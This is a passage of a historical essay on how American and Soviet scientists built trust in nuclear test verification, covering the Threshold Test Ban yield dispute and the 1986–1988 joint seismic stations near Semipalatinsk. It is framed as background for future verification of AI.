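# Trust between scientists in nuclear verification, from the 1986 seismic stations in Kazakhstan to AI verifiers

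## What rival governments could not settle before 1985

Verification means using instruments, inspections, data exchange or intelligence to check whether a state is keeping an agreement. In nuclear arms control, governments do most of this work. They own the satellites and seismic networks, and they choose the inspectors. Several times since the 1980s, though, scientists from hostile states have done part of it together. They recorded ground motion near a Soviet test site, measured nuclear explosions on each other's territory, secured weapons material in Russia and toured a North Korean reactor complex. Governments that did not believe each other gave some weight to what these scientists reported. Rival states may one day want similar checks on advanced AI, possibly with AI systems examining the evidence, and someone would have to persuade both sides to believe the checker.

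### Whom a government can believe

A state's own statement that it complies is almost worthless as evidence, because an honest state and a cheating one would say the same thing. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the usual working assumption that each country makes about the others, which is that they would cheat if they were confident enough of getting away with it.

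A government also has trouble with its own experts. The same study offers an analogy in which two countries agree to stay on their own sides of a river, and the river freezes. How thin the ice must be to keep people off it depends on how deep the water is and what they could gain on the far bank. A seismologist can measure the ice, but deciding whether it is thin enough means judging the depth and the gain, and a seismologist has no special authority on either. So two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether anyone can verify a treaty. A minister who dislikes the answer may suspect that the expert's politics influenced the measurement, and sometimes the minister will be right.

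Experts' advice could also reflect their employers' interests. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests*, a history in Russian, point out that the American agencies and laboratories that funded and carried out monitoring research had an interest in continued testing and kept telling their government that full monitoring was impossible. The Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built the bombs also opposed monitoring agreements.

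Ministers cannot redo the measurements themselves, so they need someone to vouch for them, staking a reputation on a claim that the listener cannot fully check. How much the scientist's reputation matters depends on the claim. If a scientist says that a seismometer accurately records the motion that reaches it, another engineer can test the instrument, so reputation matters little. If the scientist says that the crew lowered one device into the shaft and not two, photographs and a second witness help, but nobody can repeat the observation. A scientist may also vouch for a colleague, saying that the seismologist across the table is not handing over false numbers. No instrument can test that honesty, and the evidence for it is years of acquaintance. A government that did not share those years can only accept or reject the scientist's word.

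### Scientists as go-betweens, 1957–1972

American and Soviet scientists had been trying to help their governments resolve these doubts since the 1950s. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons, began in 1957. The participants did not speak for their governments but could reach them. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics* (1989), describes such talks as an informal back channel, useful because agencies hated to lose room for manoeuvre by exploring a new idea themselves.

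At the end of 1957 the Soviet Union proposed a two- or three-year ban on nuclear tests, and President Eisenhower suggested that technical experts first study how to police one. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that a ban was enforceable and good for the United States. In the summer of 1958 British, American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva for official talks, the Conference of Experts. They agreed on the outline of a network of monitoring stations, some inside the countries that tested, with inspections where a seismic signal looked suspicious.

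The agreement broke down almost as soon as diplomats took it up that October. The American delegation brought new data indicating that the network might need more stations. It also asked whether a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a trick that seismologists call decoupling. By von Hippel's account, the Soviet side could hardly believe that the United States would shift its position on so grave a matter for scientific reasons alone. Scientists routinely revise estimates when new data come in, but to Moscow the change looked like bad faith. Perhaps the Soviet government assumed that all scientists worked under tight political supervision, as its own had at Geneva from the start.

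The worry about cavities was justified, though theory had exaggerated the effect. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, when American experimenters fired a nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi in 1966, the cavity weakened low-frequency seismic waves about 60-fold, rather than the 200-fold or so that theory had predicted, and weakened higher frequencies less. The result came too late for the negotiators. Talks had broken down in May 1960 after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground.

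In March 1960, Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of chemical explosive in a single underground shot in Kyrgyzstan. The Soviet delegation reported that it had shaken the earth as strongly as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada would. Albert Latter, an American who had helped to work out the theory of decoupling, replied in October, "I personally do not accept the Russian statement." He complained that the Soviets had supplied no confirming details. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) recount the exchange in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* and add that the Soviet report is understandable given what seismologists have since learned about the rock in the two regions. Latter's doubt was reasonable at the time, because he had only one surprising number, no grounds to trust the people who supplied it, and no way to check it.

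The talks on missile defence went much better. In 1964, American scientists told Soviet colleagues that defences against ballistic missiles would not stop a determined attacker and would push the other side to build more missiles. They proposed a treaty to limit such defences. Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, then helped persuade their government, and the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Von Hippel, who took part in later exchanges of this kind, claims only that the scientists contributed to the result.

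This succeeded where Geneva had failed, probably because the Soviet scientists did not have to trust anyone. A physicist in Moscow could work through the argument against missile defence on a blackboard without forming any view of American honesty. The next dispute depended on the size of bombs that someone else had set off at a closed site on another continent, which could not be checked by reasoning alone.

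### A treaty that nobody could calibrate

In the summer of 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons. That equals 150,000 tons of TNT, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The negotiators had drafted the text in about three weeks and left a blank for the number, which the two leaders filled in at the summit. Both governments said they would observe the limit from March 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification, and the treaty came into force only in 1990.

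A protocol to the treaty required each side to describe the geology of its test sites and disclose the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area, so that the other side could calibrate its seismic estimates. But the two sides would exchange this information only on ratification. The United States declined to ratify because it could not measure Soviet tests well enough, partly because it lacked the data that ratification would have provided. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that even after ratification, the treaty would have given neither side a way to confirm the yields the other supplied. American analysts would therefore have had to calibrate their estimates with Soviet figures they could not check.

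Tests of this size were fairly easy to detect and to tell from earthquakes. Estimating their yield was harder to settle, and *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a 1988 conference paper, calls it "remarkably contentious" in its abstract.

Seismologists estimate yield from magnitude. An explosion sends compression waves down through the body of the Earth and up again to seismometers thousands of kilometres away. The analyst measures how far the ground moved, takes the logarithm, corrects for distance, and averages over many stations. The result is the body-wave magnitude, *m*. It rises with yield, *Y*, roughly as

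m = a + b log10(Y)

where *a* and *b* are constants that somebody has to find by experiment, from explosions whose yield is already known. American analysts knew the yields of their own tests, most of them in Nevada, and of some French ones. For Soviet tests they had almost nothing. So they used constants from elsewhere, and this is where the trouble started.

Nevada is geologically young. The rock deep beneath the test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of a seismic wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, stable crust above cold, solid rock that absorbs far less. A bomb exploded at the Soviet site therefore registers a larger magnitude than an identical bomb exploded in Nevada.

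Khalturin and colleagues quote a formula for each site, for explosions in hard rock or below the water table:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y)

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y)

Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons, the legal limit, would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(150), or 6.08. An analyst who had only the Nevada formula would calculate the yield as log10(Y) = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or about 470 kilotons, so a legal test would appear to be about three times the limit.

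Analysts in the 1980s subtracted a correction, the "bias", from the Soviet magnitude before converting it to an explosive yield, and they disagreed about how large the correction should be. The government's constants were secret, so outsiders could not reproduce the official calculation, but the two published formulas show how much a few tenths of a magnitude unit could change the estimated yield.

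| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Apparent yield of a true 150-kiloton Soviet test |
|---|---|
| None | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.20 | about 260 kilotons |
| 0.35 | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.45 | about 130 kilotons |

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that the US government settled on roughly 0.2 in 1977, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk.

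### Who accused, and who disagreed

President Reagan told a news conference in March 1983 that there was every reason to believe there had been "numerous violations" of the treaty. In January 1984 he sent Congress a report that found the evidence ambiguous but called some Soviet tests likely violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, charged that the Carter administration had known of Soviet tests with estimated yields well above 150 kilotons and had withheld the facts. An article from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute, *nuclear test detection*, puts the accusers' estimates at 260 to 800 kilotons.

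The technical case came largely from government employees and contractors. Amramina and Pilipenko name Ralph Alewine and Thomas Bache, who estimated in 1983 that several Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, and Donald Kerr, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. By 1988, Alewine headed the nuclear monitoring office of the Pentagon's research agency, and Bache managed a geophysics division at a contractor.

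The accusers had two main arguments. The first was that several Soviet tests had body-wave magnitudes well above those of American tests at 150 kilotons, but this comparison depends on the correction for differences in rock between the test sites. The second was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan had grown markedly about two years after the treaty took effect, as if the Soviets had at first kept to the limit and then stopped. That inference holds only if the early Soviet tests went right up to 150 kilotons, and the Soviet Union may instead have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

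Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey and many other seismologists took the other side. Their best evidence came from surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely miss the hot rock under Nevada, so they need no such correction. Sykes and a colleague, Ines Cifuentes, had published careful body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes for 33 Soviet explosions. When Evernden and Marsh converted these to yields, the uncorrected body waves gave figures three to four times as large as the surface waves did. The two agreed only with a correction of 0.35 or more.

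A separate method used travel times. Hot rock slows seismic waves as well as weakening them, and Soviet bulletins had for decades listed when waves from distant earthquakes reached a station at Semipalatinsk. Evernden had used those arrival times to calculate a correction of 0.45. This evidence for Soviet compliance came from routine Soviet publications, though a determined sceptic could have doubted those too.

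Evernden and Marsh acknowledged a gap in the seismologists' case. Even with a correction of 0.45, they estimated that a handful of large tests after 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected some seismological detail to explain the excess but admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated one. Sykes, using slightly different data and a correction of 0.35, estimated an average of about 153 kilotons for the six largest Kazakh tests between 1976 and 1986, with individual estimates from 140 to 176. The Soviet Union would have gained little from an extra 25 kilotons, and the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

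Amramina and Pilipenko present the quarrel mostly as state scientists against the rest, which is a little too simple. Evernden was a government employee. Some of the first studies to show the effect of the rock, in the early 1970s, came from inside the Defense Department, which cleared them for publication, but the government rejected their conclusions. Michael May of Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, wrote that its internal documents showed no evidence of Soviet cheating. The government thus disbelieved some of its own experts, and because they were divided, officials could pick the ones who suited them.

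Officials could have had an honest reason to prefer the small correction. Too small a correction makes innocent tests look like violations, while too large a correction lets real violations pass, so an official who worried more about Soviet cheating than about making a false accusation would lean towards the small one. Evernden and Marsh say that the government never gave its reasons.

Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine make a harsher charge in the abstract of their history of the negotiations, arguing that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty of the measurements to protect continued testing. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, so the two works are not independent, although the study's advisers included both Bache and Sykes. The study gives a fair example. Officials put the accuracy of seismic estimates at "a factor of two", meaning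 that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half the estimate and double it. In 1987 a Pentagon official, Robert Barker, was still telling senators that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore really be one of 300. That was possible, but the chance that a real 300-kiloton explosion would register as 150 or less is under 1 in 40, and for three such explosions in a row it is about 1 in 64,000.

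That calculation treats the error as random, different for each test, and a cheat cannot plan around random error. An error in the rock correction, however, pushes every estimate the same way. If American analysts had consistently underestimated Soviet yields, and Moscow had known it, Moscow could have tested above the 150-kiloton limit without being detected. The evidence suggested that this had not happened. When analysts applied one method to both countries, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 came out above 150 kilotons, and so did about the same number of American ones. That is what one would expect if both sides were testing up to the limit and random measurement error put some estimates above it.

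Later evidence also favours the seismologists. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020), a conference abstract, reports that a formula made for Semipalatinsk fits the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well. This comparison relies on Russia having reported those yields accurately.

Outsiders could not settle the argument over Soviet yields at the time because they had so few explosions of known yield to calibrate against. NORSAR's *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), from the Norwegian seismic observatory, still identified only one explosion in the main Soviet testing area whose yield anybody had discussed in print. It dated from January 1965, and the Norwegian team calculated its yield, about 111 kilotons, from published figures for its depth and crater size. Even that explosion was a poor reference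 because it had broken through the surface, which weakened the signal and meant that its magnitude needed a separate correction.

The people best placed to help were in Moscow, and many of them could not follow the debate. Amramina and Pilipenko recall that Soviet censors removed articles about the alleged violations, including those that cleared the Soviet Union, from the Western journals that reached Soviet libraries.

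Neither side of the American argument doubted the seismometers, but both lacked data that only the Soviet Union could let them collect. One option was for an outsider to measure the yield of a Soviet explosion on the spot, which did not happen until 1988. The other was to place instruments beside the Soviet test site and record distant earthquakes and explosions, which would show directly how well the rock there transmitted seismic waves. Evernden and Marsh called such recordings the ideal technique, and American seismologists went to Kazakhstan in 1986 to try to get them.

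## American seismologists at the Soviet test site, 1986–1988

The Americans reached Kazakhstan through physicists from both countries who had begun talking about missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to build defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Evgeny Velikhov, who ran the Soviet fusion programme and was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, responded by founding the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which argued that no such defence would work. The Federation of American Scientists, a small disarmament group founded by veterans of the wartime bomb project, wrote back warmly. That November its chairman, Frank von Hippel, and other leaders flew to Moscow, where Velikhov met them at the airport. This account comes from *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), an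 obituary of Velikhov by people who had worked with him and liked him.

The Americans did not know how much influence the Soviet scientists they had met possessed. In *Citizen Scientist* (2019), by von Hippel and Kurokawa, von Hippel recalls hoping that they had some, and says he had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev. The Americans learned that Velikhov was advising Gorbachev only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. By the time the connection became useful, the two sides had known each other for more than a year.

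On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. Its officials suggested that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and did not need more for a while, and that it might be cheating with small explosions in Kazakhstan. That October, Velikhov and von Hippel attended a conference in Copenhagen for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. Velikhov suggested that a credible third party might come and check that his country was not testing.

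This was a startling thing for a Soviet official to say. Talks on banning underground tests had failed in 1962 partly because President Kennedy wanted at least five or six inspections a year on Soviet soil and Nikita Khrushchev would allow two or three. Velikhov told the sociologist Metta Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and with Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, before he went to Copenhagen, but that actual permission came later.

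### Why only a private group could act

Von Hippel went home and looked for people to take up the idea. He found Jack Evernden, the government seismologist who had argued that the Soviet Union was keeping to the 150-kiloton limit, and Aaron Tovish of Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators. He also found Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group best known for suing the government.

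Cochran had come to the idea differently. He recalled in Hughes's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) that he had been trying to count the secret American tests in Nevada when he realised that seismometers outside the fence could pick up even small ones. Nobody would pay to monitor only the American side, so a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev and showed them to Vitaly Churkin, a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on the United States to join the moratorium. That ended the plan, presumably because Washington would not have considered a proposal that took the Soviet side.

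In April 1986 von Hippel was in Moscow with the parliamentarians and visited Velikhov, who asked whether he had any ideas. Von Hippel said he had found people willing to monitor the test site, and Velikhov replied, "Let's invite them to Moscow!" The workshop met at the Academy's headquarters in May, when Velikhov had just returned from the burning reactor at Chernobyl.

Two of the three candidates soon dropped out. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey, Evernden's employer, take part. The parliamentarians could not monitor a moratorium unless the United States joined it. That left the NRDC, which employed no seismologists but could decide for itself whether to take part. Cochran had brought the chairman of its board, a New York lawyer named Adrian DeWind, who could sign an agreement on the spot. For seismology, Cochran turned to Charles Archambeau of the University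 of Colorado, whom Tovish had brought to the meeting.

Before leaving for Moscow, DeWind and Cochran briefed John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, and the arms negotiator Paul Nitze. In a short letter to DeWind, Whitehead asked him to keep American policy in mind but neither endorsed the trip nor objected to it. Cochran took that as permission to go ahead. A federal agency could not have worked on such terms, because its participation would have committed the administration to a test-ban experiment it did not want.

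The agreement that DeWind and Velikhov signed on 28 May 1986 provided for three seismic stations near the main test site in each country, run by scientists from both countries. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, listed its aims. The partners wanted to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban or a moratorium, and that American and Soviet scientists would work together towards a ban. They also wanted baseline seismic data for designing a monitoring network. Most of these aims were political, and both signatories had declared in advance the conclusion they hoped to reach. A sceptical official in Washington could fairly hold that against them, so the seismologists they recruited and the recordings that others could inspect mattered more than the signatures.

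### Ahead of the Politburo

Velikhov wanted the Americans back within about a month. The NRDC raised roughly $1 million in three weeks, though it later put the project's first-year cost at $2.4 million. It got an export licence for the instruments in little more than a week. Archambeau persuaded Jonathan Berger and James Brune of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California to assemble a field team. The team landed in Moscow at the start of July. Cochran recalled that it brought 20 tons of equipment.

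The project then stalled. Velikhov was in hospital, and Soviet officials told the Americans that they had no permission to go near the test site. Cochran negotiated with Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a geophysicist at the Academy, who drafted a memorandum for Cochran and Velikhov to sign, stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". The concession removed an objection, and the Americans lost little by it because the Soviet Union was not testing that summer. The team flew on to Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the test site, and set up the first station on 9 July.

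The Soviet leadership had still not agreed. According to von Hippel, Gorbachev put the project to the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities while the United States gave nothing in return. Gorbachev afterwards suggested to Velikhov in private that they drop it. Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

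In his own account to Spencer, Velikhov recalled a tense meeting, mostly about Chernobyl. A Central Committee secretary who had promised to support him joined the others in asking for more study, and they complained that the arrangement lacked symmetry. After the others left, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to do. Gorbachev told him to follow the discussion, and Velikhov took this as freedom to carry on. The defence ministry separately objected that even 300 kilometres was too close to the test site, and called the project high treason.

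Both stories come from Velikhov, and they differ on whether Gorbachev leaned towards stopping. In both, the seismologists were in Kazakhstan before the Politburo had decided. By then, sending them home would have been a public act. On 14 July the Los Angeles Times, in *The World* (1986), reported the first Western monitoring station at a Soviet nuclear test site. Later that month Velikhov brought Western scientists to meet Gorbachev at a conference in Moscow. The field team presented its first seismograms there, which showed earthquakes and no tests.

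Cochran told Hughes that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. If so, the American presence depended on Velikhov's standing with Gorbachev and his willingness to risk it, and the Americans had to trust him on this without being able to check. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, Cochran and his fellow participant Roald Sagdeev recall that Velikhov was very busy and that Mikhail Gokhberg of the Academy's Institute of Physics of the Earth mostly kept the project going from day to day.

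### Three stations on granite

By the end of August the two teams had stations running at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, which form a triangle around the test site. Each is roughly 200 kilometres from the site, though published distances range from 100 to 300 kilometres. All three stand on granite that rises several hundred metres above the steppe. Hard, unbroken rock carries seismic waves well, and remote places have little background vibration. The scientists began with portable seismometers on the surface, mostly on loan from Scripps, and used them partly to measure that vibration.

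Soviet crews then drilled a hole at each station, 20 centimetres across and 70 to 100 metres deep, to get a seismometer away from surface noise. They finished the buildings by November 1986, and the American equipment was installed the following spring. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), a paper by members of both teams, described instruments covering ground movements from vibrations of 100 cycles a second to slow ones lasting an hour.

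The fast vibrations mattered most for verifying a test ban, because a cavity muffles them less than slow ones. But fast vibrations usually fade quickly with distance, so monitors wanted stations inside the country. Evernden, Archambeau and a colleague had calculated that 40 stations of this kind, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above 1 kiloton even if the explosions were muffled in cavities. Their model assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet sites and that its rock efficiently carried vibrations of 30 to 40 cycles a second. Cochran reported in April 1987 that the early recordings fitted both assumptions. In July 1986, for example, the Karkaralinsk station recorded clear energy up to at least 30 cycles a second from a magnitude 4.6 event 626 kilometres away.

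The stations could also provide evidence on the older dispute over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, even without recording a Soviet test. A seismic wave loses the same share of its strength in either direction along a path. When the United States tested a bomb in Nevada, seismologists could therefore compare the magnitude recorded near the Soviet test site with the magnitude at well-calibrated stations elsewhere. A high reading in Kazakhstan would mean that the rock there absorbed little of the wave on its way up, and would absorb equally little of a wave traveling down from a Soviet test. The difference between the two magnitudes gives the correction that American analysts had been arguing about. Distant earthquakes recorded in both countries also give this correction, but less accurately. According to Cochran, the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

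In the first week of September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions in the region, two of 10 tons and one of 20. The scientists knew the size, place and time of each explosion, so they could use them to calibrate the network. They also chose the charges to imitate a hidden nuclear test. With the 60-fold muffling measured in Mississippi in 1966, a 1-kiloton bomb in a cavity should produce roughly the same seismic signal as an unmuffled 17-ton explosion.

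All three stations recorded strong signals from all three shots, including the fast vibrations. The first waves from a large earthquake near Macquarie Island, south of New Zealand, reached the seismometer barely a minute before the waves from one of the shots, a 10-ton charge. The seismologists could easily tell the two apart because the explosion's vibrations were much faster. Opponents of a test ban had suggested that a country could hide a test by waiting for an earthquake and firing during it. According to *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (Physics Today, 1987), Archambeau concluded that a 1-kiloton test in a cavity at or near the site would be detectable more than 1,000 kilometres away. That seems to have been an extrapolation, since the three stations were only a few hundred kilometres from the shots.

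Amramina and Pilipenko collect the main findings from the technical papers of both sides:

| What the scientists measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Background noise | Much higher in Nevada at the surface, but similar at both sites in the boreholes |
| Speed of compression waves in the crust | 7.5–7.8 km/s near Semipalatinsk, 6.6–6.8 km/s in Nevada |
| Wave strength at equal distance, for explosions of equal yield | More than twice as great from Semipalatinsk as from Nevada |
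| Error in locating an explosion | 3–5 km at both sites |
| Smallest explosion that three stations could reliably detect and measure | About 0.01 kiloton (10 tons) |

The noise result meant that neither country would be at a disadvantage in monitoring the other. An error of 3 to 5 kilometres would leave inspectors a manageable 30 to 80 square kilometres to search. The detection limit is the size of the smaller calibration shots, so the network may have been able to detect smaller explosions.

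The figure for wave strength matters most for the old accusations. Doubling the strength of a wave adds log10(2), or 0.30, to the magnitude. A true difference above 0.30 supports the seismologists who wanted a larger correction than the government's 0.2, although wave strength measured a few hundred kilometres away is not quite the same quantity as the correction for stations on other continents. Amramina and Pilipenko go further, saying the experiments proved that the Soviet Union had never exceeded 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. That conclusion also relied on the joint nuclear explosions of 1988, and the stations alone could not have established it.

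### Washington and the visas

The Nevada half of the project lagged well behind. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to help choose sites on land surrounding the American test range. The administration held their visa applications until the departure date had passed. It then required the visitors, before seeing any of the proposed sites, to go to the test range, watch a nuclear explosion, and attend a demonstration of CORRTEX, a method that measures yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb.

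Reagan had invited Soviet experts to a CORRTEX demonstration in April, and his administration wanted CORRTEX measurements before it would ratify the 1974 treaty. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) called the visa condition, which required the Soviet seismologists to attend a demonstration, an attempt to make the Soviet Union accept Washington's main demand on testing. The Soviet government refused to let them attend, saying they were the wrong people for it; their specialty was indeed a different one. When they finally came in November, they could stay only seven days and could not visit the sites, so the two teams met in La Jolla, California, and picked three locations from slides, rock samples and geological maps. The administration imposed the same terms again in February 1987. Cochran complained that American scientists now had more freedom to work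 in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States.

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense and a well-known opponent of arms agreements with Moscow, criticised the project in public, and Cochran blamed him for the visa trouble. But the Commerce Department had quickly approved the export of the instruments, and the NRDC reported quiet encouragement from inside the executive branch. Schrag's book on the government's response, *Listening for the Bomb* (1989), draws on the political scientist Graham Allison, who argued against treating a government as one person making rational choices. That seems right here, since different officials helped, tolerated and obstructed the same project within a few months.

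The argument for obstruction was respectable, but the administration's wider position on testing weakened it. Velikhov recalled hearing that the State Department thought the subject too important to leave to private scientists, and elected governments do have reason to dislike private groups making arrangements with a rival on nuclear weapons. However, Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel (1987) noted in *A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* that in February 1987 the administration restated its view that the United States had to keep testing as long as it depended on nuclear weapons for its security. On that view even perfect verification would not have led to a ban, so better seismic data could embarrass the administration but do little to help it.

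The restrictions eventually ended. Cochran, in Spencer's *Tom Cochran (NRDC), 1995*, credited a threat to sue and a small change in the law. Velikhov credited a letter to Reagan that he handed to Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, in Moscow. Either or both may have helped. In February 1987, University of Nevada seismologists had already put temporary instruments at the three American sites, Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada and Deep Springs in California. The full network was running by early 1988. Soviet engineers brought their own digital recording system to Deep Springs and ran it beside the American one.

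### The 1987 shutdown

By then the Soviet government had imposed its own restrictions. Gorbachev had extended his moratorium four times, but after an American test in early February 1987 he said he was no longer bound by it. Soviet testing resumed on 26 February. Days earlier, his government had ordered the Americans to switch off their instruments for at least three days, according to The Press, in *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987).

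A few days before each test, a military officer flew to each station, and the crew shut down the instruments and sealed them. An officer was supposed to return the day after the explosion so that the crew could restart them, but getting people back to three remote sites took much longer. Over the next two months, the stations were down about half the time. The Soviet side argued that the project existed to verify a ban, which did not require measuring actual tests. It could cite the memorandum that Cochran had signed the previous July to get his team out of Moscow.

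How much the shutdowns mattered depends on what the stations were for. If two countries have banned all tests, neither has a good reason to shut off a monitor, so a shutdown is itself a warning. Portable instruments ran through the last seven months of the moratorium, and their records were real evidence against secret testing nearby during that time, though these surface instruments were less able to detect the smallest explosions than the borehole seismometers that replaced them. Once testing is legal, the host has an innocent explanation for every gap in the record. Cochran maintained that the shutdowns did not compromise the project, since its main purpose was to catch unannounced tests. He also pointed out that the NRDC was now receiving formal advance notice of Soviet tests, which no outsider had received before. But a network that is off half the time cannot record secret tests during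 that half. Foreign stations would still have caught a large test in one of the gaps, but the stations in Kazakhstan were there to find very small ones.

The shutdown also prevented the seismologists from measuring the yields of the tests their governments were arguing about. They could still use the Nevada explosions and the earthquakes to study how well the rock carried seismic waves, which was probably the stations' most useful contribution to the argument over Soviet compliance.

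A sceptic could have pressed harder on the risk of tampering. The plan was for Soviet staff to occupy the Kazakh stations continuously, while Americans would be based at the network's headquarters near Karkaralinsk and visit the others. The equipment that Berger and colleagues list includes nothing to detect tampering. These arrangements were enough for a demonstration, because the seismologists had little reason to suspect each other and could compare the recordings with those from stations abroad. A government relying on the same stations to police a treaty would have wanted more assurance than the word of the people who ran them.

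In June 1987 the NRDC and the Academy negotiated a successor agreement for five stations more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site. The stations would be allowed to record Soviet nuclear tests, and both sides would have access to the data. Academy staff would run them with occasional American help. The Soviet side accepted monitoring from this distance, which suggests that the military had objected more to foreign instruments close to the site, where they could pick up the most detail, than to foreigners measuring Soviet tests at all. After the September explosions went well, the Soviet side offered to keep the three original stations too.

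### What Congress took from it

The project had its clearest political effect within a month of the first recordings. On 8 August 1986, Representative Edward Markey held up a seismogram from Kazakhstan on the House floor. The same day, the House voted to cut off funding for all nuclear tests above 1 kiloton for a year from January 1987, as long as the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. The House had never before adopted a binding halt to testing. The NRDC reported that several moderate members, including Les Aspin, saw the stations as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed.

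The seismogram was weak evidence about Soviet testing. It showed an earthquake, and the instruments had been running for only a few weeks. It was persuasive because Americans had recorded it beside the main Soviet test site. Members of Congress could see, without understanding seismology or trusting Velikhov's word, that the Soviet government had let American scientists set up there, which American officials had said for years it would never do.

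The vote did not stop any tests, because House and Senate negotiators dropped the provision that autumn, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Iceland. The effect of the stations is also hard to separate from that of other events. The moratorium was a year old, a popular movement against the arms race had been pressing Congress since the start of the decade, and Chernobyl had frightened people around the world. Most claims for the project's influence come from its participants. Von Hippel links the stations to the 1992 law in which Congress forced an end to American testing, but by then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and legislators had other reasons to think that they could do without tests. Physics Today suggested more cautiously in 1987 that the project may have helped bring about new official talks on testing, which the two governments agreed to open that September.

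Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed seismologists who had taken part in the experiment and found that specialists already knew most of the results beforehand. Experts in both countries knew that the rock under Kazakhstan absorbed less seismic energy than the rock under Nevada, and the experiment only refined the numbers. In their view, its value lay in showing the public and politicians what seismology could do, which left less room for political speculation.

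Velikhov and Cochran both disputed the suggestion that the data had existed all along. They had a point, because specialists could not publish much of what they knew. The stations produced the first unclassified measurements of how seismic waves weakened between the two test areas, and the first public local recordings of how they spread from explosions of known size near the Soviet site. Even if experts learned little from these data, others no longer had to take their word for it. A seismologist outside government could check the argument for a larger correction against the data, and a senator's staff could ask that seismologist.

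Cochran told Hughes he had learned that scholarly papers rarely moved officials, while an international demonstration got onto the front page. He and Velikhov went on to arrange more demonstrations, including visits to secret Soviet sites and a warhead-detection experiment in the Black Sea. Cochran told Spencer that in the Gorbachev years the NRDC had better access to decision-makers in Moscow, through Velikhov, than to those in Washington, and that it did much of its work on American policy by influencing the Soviet government first.

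The American government quietly came to support the stations. Christopher Paine, who had attended the May 1986 workshop as a congressional aide and later worked for Senator Edward Kennedy, helped secure federal money to continue the programme. Officials did not want to be seen taking over the NRDC's stations, so the same Scripps team installed new instruments beside the old ones at government expense.

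## Measuring each other's explosions and warheads, 1987–1990

In 1987 the Soviet military made American seismologists switch off instruments some 200 kilometres away whenever it was about to explode a bomb. By September 1988 the two governments had agreed on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while the other side's specialists measured the yield. That month the Soviet military let American weapons scientists put a measuring cable in a hole 10 to 15 metres from a Soviet bomb.

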